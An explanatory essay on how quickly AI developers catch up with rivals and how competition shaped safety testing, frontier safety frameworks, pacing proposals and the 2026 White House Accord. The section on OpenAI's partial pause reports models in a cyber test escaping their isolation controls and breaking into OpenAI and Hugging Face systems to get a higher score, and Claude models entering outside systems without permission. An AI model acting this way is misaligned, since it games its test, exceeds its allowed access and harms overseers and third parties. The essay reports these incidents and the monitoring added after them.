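AI developers respond to rivals much faster than Boeing responded to Airbus. Boeing launched its answer to the A320neo after eight months and took almost six years to deliver it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that closely rivalled a new kind of model OpenAI had introduced four months earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI heard a rumour about a mathematical breakthrough and had its own proof within five days.

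These dates alone don't show that publicity shrinks a lead, because some rivals were already working on the same idea and would have succeeded anyway. The effect of publicity is how much sooner a rival caught up than it would have if the leader had kept quiet. Nobody can observe when the rival would have caught up without the publicity, so researchers have to estimate that date.

### How a capability reaches a rival

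Sometimes knowing that a breakthrough is possible is enough for rivals to catch up. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it could be done. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information about how it worked.

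Once a method is published, rivals can use it without running the experiments needed to find out what works. This could save them a lot of computing power, because AI companies use most of theirs on experiments and much less on training the final model. But copying has not replaced rivals' own research. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which are well behind the leaders, also use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

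Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that may never appear in a paper, such as which ideas failed. This can help the leader as much as its rivals. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies like Mistral, but the largest developers also hire from smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

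A rival can also learn from the leader's product. In *distillation*, a developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them. When DeepSeek used its R1 model as the teacher, a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 72% for R1. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34%. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough for this kind of training. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens that way.

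Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Distilled models often do better on popular tests than on other work. They may still need trial-and-error training to carry out long tasks, and a rival has to set up and pay for that training itself.

If the leader releases its weights, rivals don't need to distil anything, because they can run the model and build on it immediately.

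A developer that publishes no papers but sells access to its model therefore blocks only some of these routes, because rivals can still buy the answers they need for distillation.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Ben Cottier's Rethink Priorities study *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates how much difference publication made. Cottier looked at GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, and eight similar models.

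Seven months after GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research group, had also tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded by then. OpenAI's lead over its strongest rival was therefore much shorter than its lead over most others. Cottier also estimates that DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine months, so for a while OpenAI may have seemed further ahead than it was.

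Copying GPT-3 was much cheaper than developing it. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, while Meta spent about $6 million on its copy, OPT-175B. Part of the difference came from better chips and from methods and software that other developers had published in the meantime.

Cottier judges that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up rivals more than anything else, including free computing power from sponsors and open-source software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but did not know that a very large language model would be so useful. This is good evidence that showing something is possible can shrink a lead, at least when rivals have the means to act on it.

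But OpenAI's lead might not have lasted much longer if it had kept its papers secret. Cottier estimates that another developer would still have built a model as good as GPT-3, or discovered the scaling laws behind it, about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves as it gets larger. If the rival had already built the model, it would have caught up about as quickly as DeepMind did. If it had discovered only the scaling laws, it would still have had to build the model, so secrecy might have roughly doubled OpenAI's seven-month lead.

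OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and few people had expected a chatbot to become so popular. The launch revealed more about demand than about methods, since OpenAI had already published the main training technique. It came a month after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how commentators in China asked why the breakthrough had not happened there, and how Chinese laboratories scrambled to release their own models.

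Developers of open-weights models still took a long time to catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, compared models on four tests that were popular at the time. They found that no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, until Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 in July 2024. That was almost 17 months after OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023.

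### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The model gave OpenAI an advantage in mathematics, programming and science problems. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but it did not publish the details. It also hid the full reasoning from users, which made it harder for rivals to copy the model's abilities by training their own models on its output.

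DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with open weights and a paper describing its method. Cloutier and colleagues put R1 about 12 points behind o1 on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. At the start of the previous period, the gap between the best open and closed models had been about 36 points. An updated R1 matched o1 at the end of May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out. By another measure, Stanford University's annual AI Index, R1 was briefly level with the best American model in February 2025, according to Business Today (2026).

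Catching up probably took much less computing power than getting there first in this case too. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of what OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

OpenAI's secrecy about how o1 worked protected its advantage for four to nine months. It is less clear how much the announcement of o1 helped rivals, because several were already close. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to think. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it would later use for R1. The announcement probably made a promising line of research a priority, which could have saved DeepSeek months or only weeks.

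OpenAI also stayed ahead after losing this advantage. In April 2025 it released o3, a stronger reasoning model. On the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, o3 scores 147 and DeepSeek's updated R1, released six weeks later, scores 142. DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's best model from the previous September, but that was no longer the best model OpenAI sold.

R1 then changed how other developers released their own models. Baidu, a Chinese company that had been committed to keeping its models closed, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and named DeepSeek as one of the reasons. When one developer publishes, rivals may therefore share more as well.

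### How far behind rivals are in 2026

Most estimates of a follower's lag compare its newest model with the leader's older ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) calls this the backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that the Chinese open-weights model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed model of 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for this comparison, while the best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM's developer could take more than 3.4 months to make up those nine points.

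Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several recent measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute has also measured the lag in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Followers and leaders | What the tests measure | Lag | Period or date of report | Source |
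|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | General capability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models | General capability | 3 months | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models | General capability | 4 months | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models | Long tasks done by agents | 5 to 6 months | August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues |
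| Open and closed models | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months | August 2026 | Semafor |
| Open and closed models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

The true lags are probably towards the longer end of these ranges. Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble public tests, which makes followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Cloutier and colleagues likewise say they prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though the open-weights model Kimi K3 beats it on their tests.

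Release dates can also hide part of a lead. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic waited about 114 days between training the model behind Claude Fable 5 and releasing it. If a rival releases an equal model four months later, immediately after training it, the rival is almost eight months behind in building the model. A lead may therefore look small because the leader has already used part of it for testing.

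Estimates differ on whether rivals are catching up faster. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the time open models took to match the first leading closed model of each period fell from almost 17 months to eight and a half, and then to about five. Epoch AI's overall figure rose from three months to four. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first measures how long it takes to match a particular breakthrough and the second compares whatever models are best at the time.

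Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely", and Business Today reports an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026. But a small difference in score can represent months of work. On Epoch AI's index, open models are four months behind closed ones, though their scores are only about 5% lower than the leaders'.

Company forecasts of the lag need to be checked against a specific capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink, but those tests covered more than cyberattacks.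 Epoch AI's October figure for the lag in cyber capabilities, which treats the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the best open model, is at the lower end of Amodei's range.

The lag among the leading American developers is often less than a month. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index in June 2026 with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. According to Latent Space (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and within days OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which beat it on many measures. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record of 174 on the index, according to the 11 November 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Six days later Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it.

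Neither company could have copied the other in so little time, since training a large model takes months. They were working in parallel, so keeping a release quiet for a few weeks would have had little effect on what the rival could do. Either company could still have a larger lead that outsiders can't see. In early September, OpenAI was already training an internal model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

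### A rumour about the Navier–Stokes equations

OpenAI recently used that model to respond to a rumour. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had tried for about 90 years to find out whether a smooth flow that follows these equations can "blow up", meaning that it reaches infinite speed in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

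The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related questions for most of a year. It was a personal project, using AI tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. The Euler equations are a simpler version of the Navier–Stokes equations that leaves out the fluid's internal friction.

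OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth force.

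The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Navier–Stokes problem was wrong, so OpenAI had acted on news of a result that did not yet exist. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, the rumours credited Anthropic, and people inside OpenAI saw the proof as a victory in a commercial race. Believing that a rival has succeeded can apparently have much the same effect as real proof that success is possible.

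OpenAI might have tried the problem soon anyway. It had begun training the new model on 28 August and had seen unusually good results in mathematics. The rumour may have brought the attempt forward by only days or weeks, though it probably also made the company willing to spend more. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars".

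A result might also reach a rival through training data, and the dispute over credit is partly about this. Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and asked the company whether it had trained its model on them. He says he got no answer. He was also suspicious because very few people had been trying to produce a blowup with a smooth force, an approach developed by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

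Buckmaster also says that OpenAI wanted Alpöge left off the list of authors. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force, and says it offered to release the results at the same time.

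The pair also rushed their papers, which Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, describes as hastily published. Buckmaster apologised for how badly written they were. A computer had already checked the proofs, so the haste made the papers harder to read but did not make the results less reliable. AI safety tests rarely have this protection, because no program can certify that they have found every dangerous behaviour.

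Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, fears that researchers will now stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour can set off a huge effort by AI agents. Secrecy would be a reasonable response to a rival that can act on a hint within days. But a new AI model usually takes longer to copy than a proof, because a rival has to train it. As AI agents take over more of the research behind new models, hints about training methods could become more useful to rivals.

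### What limits catching up

OpenAI could follow up the rumour so quickly because it had an unusually strong model and enough computing power to run 10,000 agents. Most developers have much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Copying does little to close a gap in computing power if the leader can copy too. Suppose a leader has ten times its rival's computing power, and the rival publishes a method that makes training four times as efficient. If both use the method, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage. If only the rival could use it, the advantage would shrink to two and a half times. Distillation is closest to the second case, because it helps the developer with the weaker model much more.

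Copying also takes time. In Epoch AI's example, a rival that understood a new model completely on the day of its release would still need about three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. To overtake the leader, the rival would need a better idea of its own or more computing power. Leaders may also pull further ahead by using their best models to speed up their research.

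Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that American policy could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. It proposes stricter controls on chip exports and action against distillation. It cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures.

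A one-year lead would have a precedent, since Epoch AI has measured a gap of as much as 14 months since 2023, but a two-year lead would be well beyond anything in its record. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies, because they would restrict companies that sell much cheaper alternatives to its models. That doesn't make the claim false, and Epoch AI also thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is much less certain about what happens after that, because China could make more of its own chips, and Chinese companies could smuggle chips in or rent computing power abroad.

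Anthropic's proposal also doesn't depend on keeping research papers secret. It would slow rivals mainly by limiting the chips they can use, which would hold them back even if they knew every method. But it would not slow OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. Even with American models two years ahead of Chinese ones, either company could lose first place to the other by spending an extra month on tests.

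## What AI developers did to safety work under competition

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had to weigh safety testing against speed as it prepared to release o3. DeepSeek's R1 had erased most of the lead o1 had given the company. On 11 April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its safety testers only days to examine new models.

### From six months to a few days

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of a newspaper report, says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. People involved found the newer tests less thorough and short of resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. They said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

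The *Financial Times* also described two shortcuts in OpenAI's testing. The company had promised to test how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon after fine-tuning, which means training a copy further on specialised data. It had run these tests only on older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints, which are versions still in development, so the model it released could differ from the one it had tested. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

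Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

The claim that testing became shorter is fairly safe, since eight sources support it. It is harder to tell whether testing became worse, because developers can reuse tests that took months to prepare. Suppose a team needs five months to write tests for a new danger and two weeks to run them. Testing takes five and a half months for the first model and two weeks for the next, but the tests are equally likely to catch a given fault in either. Preparation probably took up some of GPT-4's six months.

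OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, also saves time by relying on automated tests. Every model the rules cover goes through these tests, and an internal advisory group can then ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

However, automated tests can miss dangers their designers did not think of, and some research is hard to speed up. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

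A tight schedule can also lower the quality of tests even when no rival has set it. Anthropic's original safety policy required a new round of tests every three months. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year and admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for showing a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. It also said that it had finished one round three days late and that the extra time had improved the results. It then doubled the interval to six months, because the shorter one had made staff put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

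OpenAI's lead shrank in January, and the report about its shorter tests came in April. That order fits the argument for secrecy, but DeepSeek cannot be the reason if OpenAI had already shortened its tests before DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI had also just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and its investors would have wanted new products whatever DeepSeek did.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

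That same month, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, with a clause about careless competitors. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

Under the new clause, OpenAI may lower these requirements if another leading developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to shifts among the leading developers.

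The clause makes most sense for misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for a nerve agent from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by making its own model refuse. The clause makes less sense for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds another chance of disaster. But it also covers models that could speed up AI research, and loss of control is one of the main worries about those models.

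Staying ahead of the least careful developer is a low standard. If a rival's safeguards rated 2 on a hypothetical scale from 0 to 10, OpenAI could lower its own from 8 to 3 and still be more careful. The condition about overall risk is much stricter, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks.

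The clause would not let OpenAI lower its precautions if a competitor caught up but took equally good precautions. It therefore only partly supports the premise that developers do less safety work when their lead shrinks.

Google DeepMind has no separate exception of this kind, but under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it considers which similar models from rivals the public can already use whenever it decides whether a dangerous capability is safe to release. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, the company regards the extra risk from its own release as probably low.

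This reasoning applies to misuse. For models that could automate AI research, Google DeepMind's list of considerations for release safeguards does not include rivals' models. For both kinds of danger, however, the company can accept its protection against theft if that protection matches what other developers use for similar models. OpenAI would have to announce that it had lowered its safeguards because of a rival. Google DeepMind makes the comparison as part of an ordinary decision, so outsiders would find it harder to check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique in the Frontier Risk newsletter, describes the new version as an improvement overall but criticizes its continued reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

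### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic changed its policy before any rival had forced it to. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Under that policy, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

The promise always had an exception, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened the exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in such a case it would also press the US government to act.

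Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. It will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, for instance, but protecting its models against theft by foreign states is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also introduced a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models, including some it uses only internally.

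Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic also gives reasons other than competition. It says its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It adds that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company may be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND says the security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers is not currently achievable. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave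 Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The change is good evidence that fear of falling behind affects what a company will promise. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of losing a lead, because Anthropic was preparing for a future race and did not cite a specific breakthrough by a rival.

#### What Anthropic promises when it is ahead

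The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic makes promises about "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The appendix contains no promise to delay in the situation described in the third row of the table.

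| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make the same argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
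| Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and at least one such competitor cannot make the argument | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would strongly consider a pause |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's policy in effect ties the time it takes for safety work to its lead over rivals. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, needs six months to show that the model is safe, and has clear evidence that its nearest rival is nine months behind. It then has to wait. If the rival announces an equal model two months later, that obligation ends. Anthropic then has to delay only if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are not yet as good.

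The first commitment would probably not apply to today's race. In November 2026, OpenAI roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 about a week after its release, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no other developer would soon match it.

Rivals' secrecy would weaken these commitments further. Anthropic has no obligation to wait if competitors hide their progress, because it cannot be sure it is ahead, or if they hide their safety work, because it cannot be sure they are careful. A rival that wanted Anthropic to slow down would therefore have a reason to publish its safety work, even if it kept its training methods secret.

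#### Critics and defenders

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company believed the danger was serious, and might have led governments to act. They expect much less effect from a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

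They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that it should push harder for regulation if only collective action can solve the problem. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and largely judges for itself whether it has met them.

They still came to a more favourable view. They doubted Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards, and no other leading developer published such regular explanations of why it considered its models safe enough to use.

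Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop major commitments if other developers were not making similar ones, but he accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but any company can do that, and the clarification does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

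The history of Anthropic's policy also includes some evidence that competition can raise standards. Within months of the first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Some companies later added filters against requests for help with biological weapons, much like those Anthropic had built to comply with its policy. Anthropic says these filters came at a reasonable cost. Companies may copy such a safeguard fairly readily because it doesn't delay their work by months. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, a kind of commitment that could make a company fall behind in the race.

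### Calls for everyone to slow down

Five months after that change, employees of the same companies asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if this ever became necessary. Their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, did not call for an immediate slowdown. Its signatories included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

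Some signatories went further. Axios reports that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared a rapid acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow it down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society has time to adapt to some new capabilities.

In September, Amodei published his essay in favour of pacing, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. He was concerned that AI systems were automating more research while becoming harder to monitor, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes leaders who wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the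 whole field because they did not think they could safely slow down alone. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported pacing through joint action by developers and government measures that change their incentives, and promised detailed proposals later.

These statements fit the models in which every developer would prefer a common limit but none wants to stop alone. They are weak evidence of what a developer would give up for safety, because a company that asks the government to restrain everybody gives up very little until the government agrees.

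A company could also support a slowdown for selfish reasons. A common speed limit would protect whichever developer was ahead when it began, and expensive safety rules could keep out smaller competitors. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, but B is improving faster and would overtake A within a year. A would gain from a limit that holds both to the same speed, even if it has no interest in safety. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the employees who signed the petition, because many of them probably own shares that would lose value in a long slowdown.

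The petition also had opponents who simply wanted AI to advance quickly. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the progress they call fast is not very fast compared with what many people worried about catastrophe expect. He accepts that letting any group control the direction of AI is risky, but he thinks people who expect much faster progress will also see a need for some collective way to steer AI.

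On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more or get worse products. Such an agreement is not automatically legal because it was made for safety reasons.

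Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption to let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce survey, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Even if the subscribers lose, the threat of similar cases could make companies reluctant to agree on a pace without government involvement.

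### OpenAI's partial pause

OpenAI slowed some of its work in the summer of 2026 after its models broke out of a test. The company was measuring their skill at cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios, they were trying to get a higher score. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

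According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and later allowed the work to resume piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it published this account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

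The new safeguards took computing power as well as time. Before the incident, OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools, for models above a certain capability level. This added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. If that figure applied across a company, a rival without monitoring could do about a fifth more of the same work with the same chips.

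OpenAI accepted these setbacks in a very close race. The leading American developers were often less than a month apart, so a two-week pause could have used up half of any lead. If companies decided how much time to spend on safety only by the size of their lead, OpenAI probably would not have stopped. Its lead apparently mattered less than a serious accident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out unusually dangerous cyberattacks. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI also said that the changes were not only a response to the Hugging Face breach, and that it was tightening its standards as its models became more capable.

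The pause was limited, however. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model with Critical cyber capability. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and launched the model within days. On 28 August, ten days after announcing that its largest run was on hold, it had also begun training the model that would solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

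OpenAI may have lost less ground to its rivals by pausing than a race model would assume, or it may have lost more. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. If these companies also stopped work to repair their controls, OpenAI's pause would have set it back less than two weeks relative to them.

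### Outside assessors and the White House Accord

In the autumn, some developers gave outsiders a closer view of their safety work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements OpenAI made in November with METR and three other organisations. The organisations work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information or ask them to delay publication.

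Assessors like these could notice that a company had cut a test short, which outsiders would otherwise learn only from a leak. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of continuous observation makes pacing easier to sustain. However, the assessors cannot stop a release. They can make rushing more embarrassing, but the embarrassment will matter less to a company that believes its rivals are rushing just as much.

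The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks for outside checks at all six companies that signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other systems;
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
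- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement.

The companies later agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They should have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committees to meet by then to review compliance.

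Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all made the same commitments, so none of them falls behind the others just by keeping them. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or specify one testing method. A company could choose an undemanding auditor and save weeks, much as Boeing influenced what its regulator examined. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could reduce this problem if the standards are strict.

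The Accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring treats this as a retreat, contrasting the Accord with a June order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. The Accord is evidence of what the companies are willing to sign in a close race, but it can't yet show whether they will follow it because the first deadline is still ahead.

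### Revenue, automation and government pressure

A developer can also cut safety work for reasons largely unrelated to its lead. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. This was only weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

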